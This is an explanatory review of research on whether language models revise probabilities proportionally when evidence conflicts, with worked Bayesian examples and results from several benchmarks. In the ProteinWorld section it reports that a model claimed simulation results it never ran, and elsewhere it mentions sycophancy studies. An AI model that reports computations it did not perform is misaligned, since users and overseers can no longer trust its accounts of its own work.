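# Do language models update proportionally when later evidence contradicts earlier evidence?

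## What counts as updating by the right amount

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. People increasingly use these models for work in which evidence comes in pieces, as when a patient mentions one symptom and then another, a search brings up an article and later its correction, or a user objects to an answer. When a later piece counts against what the earlier ones suggested, the model may update too little and keep a conclusion that the evidence no longer supports, or update too much and let whatever it read last decide the matter.

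Bayes' rule, from probability theory, specifies how much a belief should change in response to new evidence. Psychologists have compared people with this standard since the 1960s, and research on language models has adopted many of their tasks and formulas. In this research, a model's "belief" in a claim is the probability it assigns to the claim, which can be estimated from its output in several ways. This use of the word implies nothing about whether the model has inner experience.

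### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 75% has odds of 3. The belief before a piece of evidence is the prior, and the belief after it is the posterior. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

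posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader wants to know whether a company's board agreed last week to sell it. The reader starts at 50%, or odds of 1. A newspaper then reports a sale. This newspaper prints such a story in 90% of cases when a board has agreed to sell and in 10% of cases when it has not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds rise to 9 and the reader's belief to 90%. The next day, a banker says there is no deal. Bankers say this in 25% of cases when there is a deal and in 75% of cases when there is not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. The odds fall from 9 to 3 and the reader's belief to 75%.

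So the reader should still think a sale more likely than not, even though the banker contradicts the newspaper. A model that ended at 85% would have under-updated, moving less than the rule requires for that prior and evidence, and one that ended at 50% would have over-updated.

Now the reader learns that the newspaper's tipster has access to the boardroom only half the time and otherwise tosses a coin. The earlier figures of 90% and 10% still hold when he has access, but when he tosses a coin, the story appears half the time whether or not there was a sale. The chance of the story is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 given a sale and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3 without one. The newspaper's ratio drops from 9 to 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Multiplying this by the banker's 1/3 gives odds of 7 to 9 for a sale.

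| What the reader has to go on | Odds of a sale | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 50% |
| The newspaper's story, at face value | 9 | 90% |
| The story and the banker's denial | 3 | 75% |
| The same, with the tipster half random | 7/9 | 44% |
| The denial alone, the story withdrawn | 1/3 | 25% |

The mixture of 0.7 and 0.3 is a simple case of a general result. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, the economists Noor and Yang (2026) describe a reasoner who gives some trust to the stated account of where a report came from and the rest to an alternative account. They prove that such a reasoner still follows Bayes' rule, applied to the weighted average of the two accounts. This trust also changes with the evidence. A reader who knew about the tipster all along would put the chance that the tipster had access this time at 50% after the story and at about 38% after the banker's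 denial, because the denial makes the coin toss the more likely explanation. The 44% already includes this change, so it needs no further adjustment.

### Rebutting, undercutting and retraction

The banker and the news about the tipster both lower the belief, but in different ways. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher Pollock illustrates the difference with swans. Someone has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all of them are. This is rebutting evidence, a reason to think the conclusion false. Then Simon, whom the listener trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. This is undercutting evidence, because it weakens the inference from Herbert's saying something to its being true. It is not evidence about the colour of swans, since an incompetent person may be right by accident. In Pollock's account, Simon's remark also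 restores the belief that all swans are white, because it removes the only argument against it.

The banker's statement is rebutting evidence, while the news about the tipster is undercutting evidence. That news is not itself evidence about the sale. If the paper had reported that the board refused to sell, the same news would have strengthened the belief in a sale. So the direction of the update depends on the earlier evidence being undercut. A reasoner has to recall which way that evidence pointed and reassess its strength.

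Retraction is the limiting case. When someone withdraws an earlier statement without asserting its opposite, the newspaper's ratio becomes 1, and the belief goes to the 25% that the banker alone supports. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) explain in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* that withdrawing a statement removes it from the list of premises, while denying it adds a new premise. A reader who treated the withdrawal as a report of no sale, just as strong as the original story, would count the withdrawal twice, replacing the 9 with 1/9 and ending near 4%.

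After one piece of evidence is withdrawn, the rest may well still support the old conclusion. In an example from Park and colleagues, the rule is to choose the candidate with priority or, if there is none, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both, so B is still the right choice after someone withdraws the priority. Pollock states the same principle more generally, that a conclusion stands as long as one undefeated argument for it remains. In the example of the sale, suppose the banker had confirmed the deal with a ratio of 3. Both reports together would give 96%, and withdrawing the newspaper's story would leave 75%, so the answer should stay the same but the confidence should fall.

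Whether a retraction fully erases an item depends on how the retractor chose it. In *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025) controlled this choice in an experiment on people. A box holds one "truth ball", yellow or blue with equal chance, and four noise balls, two of each colour. Participants see balls drawn with replacement and say how likely it is that the truth ball is yellow. A yellow draw has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Occasionally the experimenters pick an earlier draw at random and reveal whether it was noise, in which case it is retracted. The paper proves that if the pick does not depend on what the draw was, the belief after a retraction should equal the belief of someone who never saw the draw. In this experiment, retracting a yellow draw should also move the belief exactly as far as a new blue draw would.

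The proof fails when the checker searches for noise. Two yellow draws warrant a belief of 69%. If a random check shows that one of them was a noise ball, the belief should fall to 60%. But if the checker searches for noise balls and announces one, the draw the checker passed over is more likely to be the truth ball, and the correct belief is 67%. Someone who hardly moves after such a retraction has made no mistake. Fact-checkers and journal editors do choose their targets, so some of the stubbornness found in experiments with realistic corrections can be correct reasoning. Gonçalves and colleagues avoided this problem and still found that people moved about 50% less after a retraction than after an equivalent new draw. They argue that retractions are harder to process because they inform only through the item retracted. People also answered more slowly and less accurately after retractions,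 which fits this explanation.

### Two weights instead of one

The usual way to measure how far a reasoner falls short of Bayes' rule or overshoots it comes from the economist David Grether, who studied human judgment around 1980. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule turns the product of the prior odds and the likelihood ratio into a sum, and each term of the sum gets a weight.

log posterior odds = prior weight × log prior odds + evidence weight × log likelihood ratio

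Under Bayes' rule, both weights are 1. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) describes an evidence weight below 1 as under-reaction to the new signal and one above 1 as over-reaction. It describes a prior weight below 1 as neglect of the base rate (how common the thing was to begin with) and one above 1 as excessive attachment to it. Because the formula is linear in the logarithms, both weights can be estimated with an ordinary regression over many problems. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) instead gave language models explicit weights in the prompt, and their updates shifted in the direction and by roughly the amount that the weights implied.

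The weight a model gives its prior and the weight it gives new evidence are independent, so a model that discounts new evidence may also discount its prior. Suppose a model assigns a claim a probability of 90%, and has a prior weight of 0.75 and an evidence weight of 0.5. When it reads new evidence about the claim, it partly discounts both its earlier belief and that evidence.

| Likelihood ratio of the next report | Bayes' rule | The model |
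|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (contrary) | 75% | 75% |
| 1 (irrelevant) | 90% | 84% |
| 3 (supporting) | 96% | 90% |

The two faults cancel on the contrary report, so the model appears to update by exactly the right amount. But the supporting report leaves its confidence unchanged, and an irrelevant report lowers it. A study that tested only contrary reports of this one strength would make the model look Bayesian.

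A single update that is too small is just as ambiguous. Suppose another model goes from 90% to 84% after the contrary report, when it should have gone to 75%. An evidence weight of 0.5 with a correct prior weight would produce this result, but so would a prior weight of 1.25 with a correct evidence weight. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) makes the same point about the human literature: insufficient movement away from the prior does not show whether people overweight the prior or underweight the evidence. To distinguish the two, an experiment has to vary the prior and the strength of the evidence separately.

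Distrust of the prompt is another possible explanation, and I doubt that most tests can exclude it. If a prompt states that a witness is right 90% of the time, a model trained on text full of unreliable claims might discount that figure. It would then seem to update too little while following Bayes' rule on its own assumptions. Noor and Yang offer a way to check. In Grether's formula, only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters, but a distrustful reasoner also takes into account how rare the report is. They compare two text messages asking for money. A relative sends one with probability 2/3 when in need and 1/3 when not, while an acquaintance does so with probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001. The ratio is 2 for both. If there is a 10% chance that the message comes from a scammer who always asks, the ratio falls to 1.75 for the relative's message and to about 1.001 for the acquaintance's.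 A reasoner who fully trusts the stated probabilities but gives evidence too little weight would respond equally to both messages.

### When order may matter

Bayes' rule gives the same final belief whatever order the evidence comes in, because it combines evidence by multiplication. If the banker speaks first, the belief falls from 50% to 25%, then rises to 75% with the newspaper's story, which is where it also ends if the story comes first. An order effect is a difference in the final belief that comes only from the order of the same evidence. It is called primacy when the first items have more influence and recency when the last ones do.

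The two-weight formula shows how order effects can arise. Each time a new item arrives, the reasoner applies the prior weight again to everything before it, so a prior weight below 1 produces recency, where later items count more. For example, the model with a prior weight of 0.75 and an evidence weight of 0.5 starts at 50% and ends at 57% if the banker speaks last, but at 67% if the newspaper does. With a prior weight of 1 and the same evidence weight, it would end at 63% in either order. A prior weight above 1 produces primacy, where earlier items count more.

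All this holds when the fact is fixed and the pieces of evidence are independent given that fact. If the banker had only read the newspaper, his agreement would add nothing. Multiplying the ratios would then give the wrong answer, but the order of the evidence would still not matter. When the fact can change, the timing of the evidence matters. Pollock imagines someone who looks at one clock tower, then another, and reports that the two clocks agree. That person assumes that the first clock did not jump in the meantime. We constantly rely on such assumptions, but they become less safe as time passes. Last month's report on a company's plans deserves less weight today than it did then, and a prior weight below 1 may be right for a quantity that drifts.

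A later document may also replace an earlier one, as a June price list replaces the one from March. The model should then go by the documents' dates, not their order in the prompt, so swapping two dated lists should change nothing. If the documents are undated, their order is a clue, because the later message in a conversation is usually the newer one. An experiment on order effects therefore has to make clear that the fact does not change over time and that no item replaces another. Otherwise, a preference for the latest item is not clearly an error.

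### Three ways to read a model's belief

Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every possible token. Researchers can pose a multiple-choice question and read the probabilities of the answer letters. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) do this in *BayesBench*. They ask each question several times and rotate the answers through all the positions, because models tend to favour certain positions in a list. The method gives fine gradations without asking the model to produce a number. But one such probability may be a poor guide to how firm a belief is. A model that gives 50% to heads on the next toss might have been shown two tosses or two hundred, and the next few tosses should change its estimate far more if it has been shown only two.

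Token probabilities are also awkward to use in reasoning mode, where a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. That reasoning has usually already settled on an answer, so the probability of the final letter tends to be close to 1 however weak the evidence was. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study built on a guessing game about animals, therefore uses token probabilities for models without a reasoning mode and asks reasoning models to state a probability.

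Stated numbers work with any model, including those whose makers do not release token probabilities. They are often too high, according to the review of earlier work in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), and they can differ from the internal probabilities. One suggested cause is that grading answers as simply right or wrong rewards guessing over admitting doubt. Token probabilities are not necessarily more accurate. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that rank the two methods in opposite ways, and shows that the ranking can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers are the same.

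If a model exaggerates all its log odds by the same factor, the estimated prior weight is still correct, because the beliefs before and after the evidence are exaggerated equally. Only the estimated evidence weight is too large, by that same factor. Random error in the stated prior does more damage because it biases the estimated prior weight towards zero, which makes a reasoner seem to forget its prior. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* reports this problem in human subjects and corrects for it using the true prior, which the experimenters knew.

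*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether the probability a model states is the belief it acts on. If it is, someone who knows the probability should learn nothing more about the facts from seeing the model's choice. Suppose a model gives each of two patients a 30% chance of being ill but orders a scan for only one of them. If, over many such pairs, the patients with scans turn out to be ill more often, the model used information in its choices that its stated probabilities didn't reflect. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred an underlying belief from many different responses to the same case and measured how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability retains. The share was over 90% for the best models but much lower for weak ones, so a low evidence weight in a small model may partly be due to measurement error.

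Many benchmarks record only the model's chosen answer. This is easy to do, and the answer is what users see, but it changes only when the belief crosses a threshold. In the example of the sale, the banker's denial lowers the belief from 90% to 75%, and the answer stays "sold". The news about the tipster lowers it from 75% to 44%, and the answer changes. The two steps reduce the odds by similar factors, 3 and 3.9, but a benchmark that records only answers would count the first as no update and the second as a complete reversal. Asking the question many times and counting the answers recovers some of the lost detail.

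Under any of these readings, most real documents have no known likelihood ratio. Researchers can then only check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. One such check is whether they satisfy the martingale property, which *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes as the requirement that a rational agent be unable to predict its own updates.

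### How people do on the same kind of task

The classic measurements on people come from tasks with bags of coloured chips. One bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, the other the reverse, and the experimenter draws from one of them without saying which. Each red chip multiplies the odds that it is the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7. After 8 red and 4 blue chips, the blue chips cancel four of the red ones, so the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, and people should be about 97% confident that the bag is mostly red. They typically say 70 to 80%, though 70% would be the right answer after a single red chip.

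With even prior odds, those answers correspond to an evidence weight of about 0.25 to 0.4 in the two-weight formula. This agrees with the rule of thumb in *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013), which dates from the 1960s, that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should. Edwards found that changes of opinion were orderly and usually proportional to the Bayesian figure, but "insufficient in amount". He attributed this mostly to how people combine evidence, since they seemed to understand well enough what each chip meant by itself.

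The shortfall varies with the task, though. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments in which it shrank when each chip carried less information and stayed the same when there were more chips. People came closest to Bayes' rule when they answered with odds on a logarithmic scale, so some of their apparent caution may be a reluctance to write down a number like 97%. Samanta and colleagues based their tests of language models on this task, with coin tosses in place of chips.

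## Experiments where the correct update can be calculated

Most documents don't come with a likelihood ratio, but an experimenter can produce evidence that does. The experimenter picks a process, such as flipping a coin with a certain bias, and shows a model the results one at a time. Because the experimenter knows the process, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the right belief after each result and compare the model's answer with it.

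The simplest case is a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start (a uniform prior), the probability of heads on the next flip after k heads in n flips is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After 14 heads in 20 flips, this is 15/22, or 68%, slightly below the observed 70% because the uniform prior works like one extra head and one extra tail. If the next ten flips are all tails, the estimate should fall to 15/32, or 47%. But after 140 heads in 200 flips, the same ten tails should only lower it from 70% to 67%. To update correctly, a model therefore has to keep track of the number of earlier flips as well as its current estimate.

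Other tasks set the prior and the evidence separately. *CogBench* (2024) adapts psychology experiments for language models. In one of them, a wheel of fortune sets the prior, and two urns with different mixtures of coloured balls set the likelihoods. People doing this task give roughly equal weight to the prior and the evidence, and both weights are less than 1.

### Coin flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested small open models from 2023 and 2024. They first asked for a coin flip without showing any earlier flips, using 50 wordings such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. They then stated a bias in sentences like "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time." Base models, which have only learned to predict text, still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%, whatever the value of X.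 Instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow instructions, did somewhat better, especially when X was 0 or 100. Showing example flips worked better than stating the bias. Three flips in the prompt improved the estimates considerably, although even a hundred did not make them fully accurate.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayes' rule and err mainly because they start from bad priors, but one of their experiments complicates this.

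In that experiment, models received 50 flips of a coin with 75% heads, followed by 50 flips with 25% heads. The researchers then fitted a rule that multiplies the earlier counts of heads and tails by a discount factor before adding each new flip. This factor corresponds to the prior weight in the two-weight formula, and when it is below 1, older flips count for less. The best-fitting factor was 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, 0.88 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.31 for a small instruction-tuned Gemma 2.

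With factors this low, earlier flips soon lose most of their influence. Suppose that 38 of the first 50 flips are heads. An observer who assumes that the coin stays the same would need 26 tails in a row to bring the estimate down to 50%. With a factor of 0.88, about four tails are enough, and with 0.31, one is. This isn't clearly an error, since the coin did change and the prompt did not rule that out. But it makes bad priors an unlikely explanation for lasting errors, because even with a factor of 0.91, the starting belief keeps less than 1% of its influence after 50 flips.

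Samanta and colleagues, at Meta and Columbia University, moved the coin task into a conversation. It is the first of four environments in their benchmark, BayesBench. They tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They showed each model 100 flips of a coin with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads, one flip per message. At each step, the prompt included the running totals, and the model had to predict the next flip by answering A or B. The researchers averaged the results over both ways of assigning the letters to heads and tails.

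The models usually updated in the right direction, and their estimates for the three coins moved further apart as the flips accumulated. But smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to the middle, while larger models' estimates often went too far towards 0 or 1. Miscounting can't explain these errors, because the prompt included the totals.

The error also depended on how many flips each message contained. Qwen 2.5 3B, which showed the largest difference, had an average error of 26 percentage points with one flip per message, 15 with ten, and 18 with all hundred in one message. Always answering 50% would give an error of about 18 points, so with one flip per message this model did worse than if it had ignored the flips.

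The overshoot of the larger models is harder to interpret. Samanta and colleagues prompted the models for a prediction, and the best prediction for a coin with 75% heads is heads every time. A model that puts 98% on the letter for heads may therefore be choosing the best prediction, not estimating that the coin lands heads 98% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their multiple-choice questions do not measure a model's belief directly, and that another format might give different probabilities.

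Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, found that the form of the question strongly affects which evidence a model follows. They measured the probability the model gave to heads as the next outcome in a sequence, and separately asked it how many heads to expect in the next hundred flips. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next-outcome probability followed a record of 64 flips fairly closely but hardly responded to a stated rate, while the hundred-flip estimate did the reverse. They suggest this is one reason flips outweighed stated biases in the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, who used next-token probabilities.

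They mainly asked how many new flips an existing belief is worth. They gave nine open models (8 to 397 billion parameters) either a record of 64 flips or a summary of its counts, then added 16 new flips and measured how much the old and new evidence each influenced the answer. In either form, the old flips together should count four times as much as the new ones. Pulling all estimates towards the middle doesn't change a model's score, because it shrinks both influences by the same factor.

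The last column of the table applies the results to an example in which 75% of the old flips and 25% of the new ones are heads. It leaves out the small effect of the uniform prior.

| Form of the first 64 flips | Worth in new flips | Estimate after 16 contrary flips |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value, in any form | 64 | 65% |
| Record of the flips | 20 to 53 | 53 to 63% |
| Summary of the counts | 9 to 151 | 43 to 70% |
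| Either form, after reasoning that writes out the counts | 58 to 67 | 64 to 65% |

All nine models gave the record too little weight, so contrary flips would move them too far. When given a summary, some would move much too far and others too little. Li and colleagues argue that a model keeps an answer but not the evidence behind it, and rereads the text to work out how firm the answer is. Similarly, in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), a model trained towards Bayesian answers lost more accuracy when it had to carry a running belief forward than when it could look back over all the evidence at the end.

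### Reasoning before the answer

Writing out the counts nearly removed the error in the coin task, but the models also followed the written count when it was wrong. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of reasoning in a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some of them blocked in each round, and then names the 90% button.

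In this game, contrary evidence is stronger than supporting evidence. Each red result from a button multiplies the odds that it is the special one, relative to any other button, by 1.8 (0.9/0.5). Each green result multiplies those odds by 0.2 (0.1/0.5), so one green cancels almost three reds. After two reds and a green from the same button, a player should prefer a button that nobody has pressed.

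The researchers collected 4,600 games from 46 people and more than 55,000 from language models. People and the best model, GPT-5 mini, both found the right button in about 61% of games, compared with 25% for guessing. The best quarter of the people scored about 7 points higher. To separate weighing evidence from gathering it, the researchers calculated what a perfect Bayesian would have chosen after seeing the same results as each player. More reasoning greatly reduced errors in weighing evidence but only slightly improved the choice of which buttons to press. The best reasoning models weighed evidence as well as people or better. Models with little or no reasoning did hardly any better in long games than in short ones, so they made little use of the additional evidence.

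Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a memory parameter, which is 1 minus the prior weight. A positive value means that results lose influence over time. At 0.2, a result from ten rounds ago keeps about 11% of its influence. Early results gain influence if the value is negative. The best models had values close to 0, while some poor models had positive values and others had negative ones, so weak reasoners have no common tendency to overweight or underweight old evidence.

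One example of stubbornness comes from a game played by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The evidence favoured button C at first, then button A from about halfway through. According to the fitted memory, the model followed this change at high reasoning effort but continued to favour C at low effort. This is only one game, but proportional updating matters most when the evidence reverses like this.

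*From Prompts to Posteriors*, from the University of Oxford, tested models on harder calculations using two tasks. In 20 Questions, the model has to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. ProteinWorld is an invented laboratory with eight fictional kinds of protein and six experiments. Each world has new names and numbers, so a model can't rely on what it learned in training. The prompt gives the prior, the statistical properties of each protein and the results so far, and the model states a probability for each protein.

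In a smaller example with four proteins and equal priors, an experiment gives a value of −1.47. This result is about 29 times as probable for Xylocorein as for the only other plausible protein, so Xylocorein should get a probability of 97%. Without reasoning, Google's Gemma 4 31B gave it 64%. The model correctly ranked Xylocorein first, but its evidence weight was only about 0.17, lower than that of people in the task with bags of chips. With reasoning, it gave exactly 97%.

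The full results show the same contrast. Without reasoning, Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, two Gemma 4 models and Qwen 3.6 all moved far from the exact probabilities after a few experiments. They ended up giving the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian reasoner that chose its own experiments did. The Gemma models and Qwen 3.6, which are newer, also have a reasoning mode. With it, their divergence from the exact answer in ProteinWorld was close to zero, however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian reasoner throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or cases where a model reached its token limit before finishing. Models also tended to recheck a correct answer for thousands of tokens.

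In 20 Questions, the reference comes from the model's own judgments about the correct answer to each question for each animal. Gemma 4 31B with reasoning was mostly consistent with these judgments for up to ten questions. This test is weaker because a model that wrongly judged that penguins can fly would still pass if it ruled them out after learning that the animal can't fly.

A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the likelihoods, so the usual solution is to simulate many random cases. The table shows the answers Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in one example of this version after two experiments.

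| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

Without code, the model described the simulation it needed and reported results, although it had run nothing. When told not to simulate, it reasoned from average values and assigned zero probability to two proteins that should have received 42% between them. Under Bayes' rule, later evidence cannot correct this error, because no likelihood ratio can raise a probability of zero. With code, the model wrote a correct simulation and came within about two percentage points of the reference for every protein. Not all reasoning models invent results, since Gemma 4 31B recognised that it could not run code and approximated instead.

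The designers of some earlier systems did not trust language models to update probabilities, so they kept the probabilities in an outside program and used the model only to answer questions about particular animals. In 20 Questions, the three reasoning models did about as well on their own as with a rebuilt version of one such system.

### From a belief to a prediction

The second environment in BayesBench uses film ratings to test whether models that work out a hidden fact also use it in their predictions. Samanta and colleagues derived four types of viewer from real data, described them to the models, and then revealed 50 ratings by a new viewer. The models had to identify the viewer's type and predict the viewer's rating of another film. Neutral labels replaced the titles and genres, so the models couldn't rely on knowledge about films.

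The researchers scored both answers by how much probability the model put in the wrong place, from 0 for a perfect match to 100. Llama 3 70B came closest on the type, with an error of 45 compared with 61 for Llama 3 3B, but its error on the rating was 53, compared with 28 for the smaller model. Some models predicted ratings modestly better when told which type they had found most likely. The comparison is a little unfair to all the models because the prompt gave only each type's average ratings, while the Bayesian reference used the full distributions. The smaller model's advantage on ratings may also be partly an effect of the scoring, since a prediction spread over all five ratings is never very far from the right one.

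*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) introduces a different benchmark, also called BayesBench, and reports a related gap between a model's accuracy on one source of evidence and how well it weighs two. GPT-5 Mini estimated lengths and positions perfectly from text, but combined text with images inefficiently.

### Judging the strength of the evidence

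All the exact tests supply the strength of the evidence or make it easy to compute. Coin flips only need counting, and ProteinWorld lists the mean and variance of every measurement. Edwards thought people's caution came mostly from how they combine evidence, which is the step these tests measure. Recent reasoning models perform it almost perfectly when the numbers are in the prompt. But a newspaper article or a patient's description comes without numbers, and a model that misjudges the strength of that evidence will reach the wrong belief even if its arithmetic is correct. A prompt full of means and variances is also obviously a statistics problem, and a model that applies Bayes' rule there may not do so when a user mentions in passing that an article has been corrected.

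The last two environments in BayesBench use ordinary language and have no exact posterior, but Samanta and colleagues could still check whether the same facts led to the same belief. In one environment, they took 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They split each post into parts and revealed them in order. In one condition the model read the parts, and in the other it talked with a simulated user who told the same story. The models were less likely to blame the poster in conversation, especially early on. When the forum had judged the poster at fault, most of the evidence for this came late, and the smaller models tended to stay on the user's side.

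The other environment is about medical urgency, where the strength of the evidence depends on who is speaking. "Worst pain ever" means less from a patient who exaggerates than from one who reports accurately. A simulated patient described symptoms over several messages, and the model chose among four levels of urgency. Even with accurate patients, models raised 54 to 95% of the urgent cases to "emergency". By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models assigned a probability of about 80% to the patient's true reporting style, but their errors about urgency stayed roughly the same as more symptoms came in. Several of the medium-sized and large models made smaller errors when the prompt included the reporting style they had inferred, so they had not been fully applying it to what the patient told them.

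## Tests of whether a model's probabilities fit together

Researchers can also test updating on ordinary documents by asking the model how strong the evidence is. They ask how probable a claim is, and how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. They use Bayes' rule to calculate a posterior from these answers, then show the model the evidence and compare its new answer with that posterior. The test works even when researchers don't know whether the claim is true. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability that a company was sold, and expects a newspaper to report the sale in 90% of cases where it happened and 10% where it didn't. The posterior is 90%, so if the model answers 73% after reading the report, it has updated too little by its own estimates.

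It matters whether the model can see its earlier answers, because it could then calculate a new answer that fits them. *From Prompts to Posteriors* compares separate conversations with a single one in a more basic test of whether probabilities for related future events obey the laws of probability. If a model gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to another that excludes it, someone could sell it a bet on each, with a payout of 1.00 per bet, for a total of 1.10, but at most one bet would pay out. Such losses are easier to avoid within one conversation than across many.

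*BASIL* (2025) compares stated and calculated posteriors in this way to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) does the same with GPT-4o and Claude, and finds a close match in a scenario about a pilot. But over 95% of each model's likelihood ratios were infinite, because the model gave the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. The calculated posterior is then 100% for any prior above zero, so a model that always answered close to 100% would pass.

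### Updates that are too small

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) used token probabilities instead of numbers stated by the model. In one of their ten categories, the hypotheses are novelists. The probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" after the words "My favourite author is" give the prior odds. Putting "I prefer reading social observers" in front gives the posterior odds. To get the likelihoods, the researchers named each author first and measured the probability of "social observers" after "I prefer reading". They could then compare the change from prior to posterior odds with the ratio of the likelihoods, which should match under Bayes' theorem.

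expected update = log likelihood ratio

observed update = log posterior odds − log prior odds

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between how much a model's probabilities change after it sees evidence and how much they should change under Bayes' theorem. Imran and colleagues calculated it from 6,460 comparisons for base models from five families, with up to about 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote the test material, which had at least five hypotheses, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening conversations for each category.

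The coefficient was positive in every model and rose with model size. But as a correlation, it doesn't measure how far a model moves. A model that always moved a tenth as far as it should would have a correlation of 1. The slope of the observed updates against the expected ones does measure this, and it was below 1 in every model. The table shows the largest model the paper lists from each family. The last column applies each model's slope to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, starting from a probability of 50%.

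| Model | Correlation | Slope | Belief after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Falcon 3, 10 billion | 0.69 | 0.35 | 68% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.68 | 0.40 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.74 | 0.46 | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.74 | 0.48 | 74% |
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 90% |

For Llama 3.1, the exact slope is 0.457, so the newspaper's story multiplies the odds by 9^0.457, or about 2.7, instead of 9. The banker's denial then lowers the belief from 73% to 62%, whereas Bayes' rule would lower it from 90% to 75%. These models also updated in the expected direction in only 68 to 76% of comparisons.

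Imran and colleagues say that the reason for the low slopes is unclear, but one clue is that the slope was lower for evidence texts that the model considered less probable. Some evidence texts were two words long, such as "subtle irony", and others ran to several lines. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long text is always improbable. Its likelihood ratio also accumulates small differences from every word, including words that have nothing to do with the choice of author. The calculated ratio may therefore exaggerate how strongly the text favors one hypothesis over another.

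Random error in the expected updates would also flatten the slope. Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026) showed this for a similar slope in *The α-Law of Observable Belief Revision in Large Language Model Inference*. When they altered their record of the evidence to favour a wrong answer in 40% of cases, the slope fell from 1.16 to 0.85, even though the models' answers had not changed.

Such noise also lowers the correlation, so the measured correlations limit how much of the shortfall it can explain. If the errors are random and independent, the true slope is at most the measured slope divided by the square of the correlation. For Llama 3.1, this limit is 0.457/0.739², or 0.84, and a slope of 0.84 would take the belief from 50% to 86%. The limit is below 1 for all five models in the table, so random noise probably doesn't explain all of the under-updating. This calculation doesn't cover systematic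 errors, such as an exaggerated ratio for every long text.

The reversed order is another difficulty, because even a perfect predictor of text could fail this test. The order of two facts doesn't matter in Bayes' rule, but a base model predicts text, and people may write different things when they name an author and then explain the choice than when they start with their tastes. The method also subtracts the prior odds in full, which assumes a prior weight of 1, so it can't show whether a model also gives its prior too little or too much weight.

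*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the coefficient to games. In the early rounds, beliefs measured inside the model followed Bayes' rule much more closely than its stated beliefs, but the updates became less Bayesian as the games went on.

### A proposed law for repeated updates

Farmer and colleagues argue that a single exponent, α, describes how instruction-tuned models revise their probabilities for a set of candidate answers.

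log new probability = α × (log old probability + log evidence) + constant

In terms of the two-weight formula, the prior weight and the evidence weight are both α. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 questions from four benchmarks, mostly in science and mathematics, and asked for a probability for each candidate answer. They then showed the models the results of an automatic check and asked again. The average exponent was 1.16, which indicates slight over-updating. At that value, evidence with a ratio of 9 would raise a belief from 50% to 93%.

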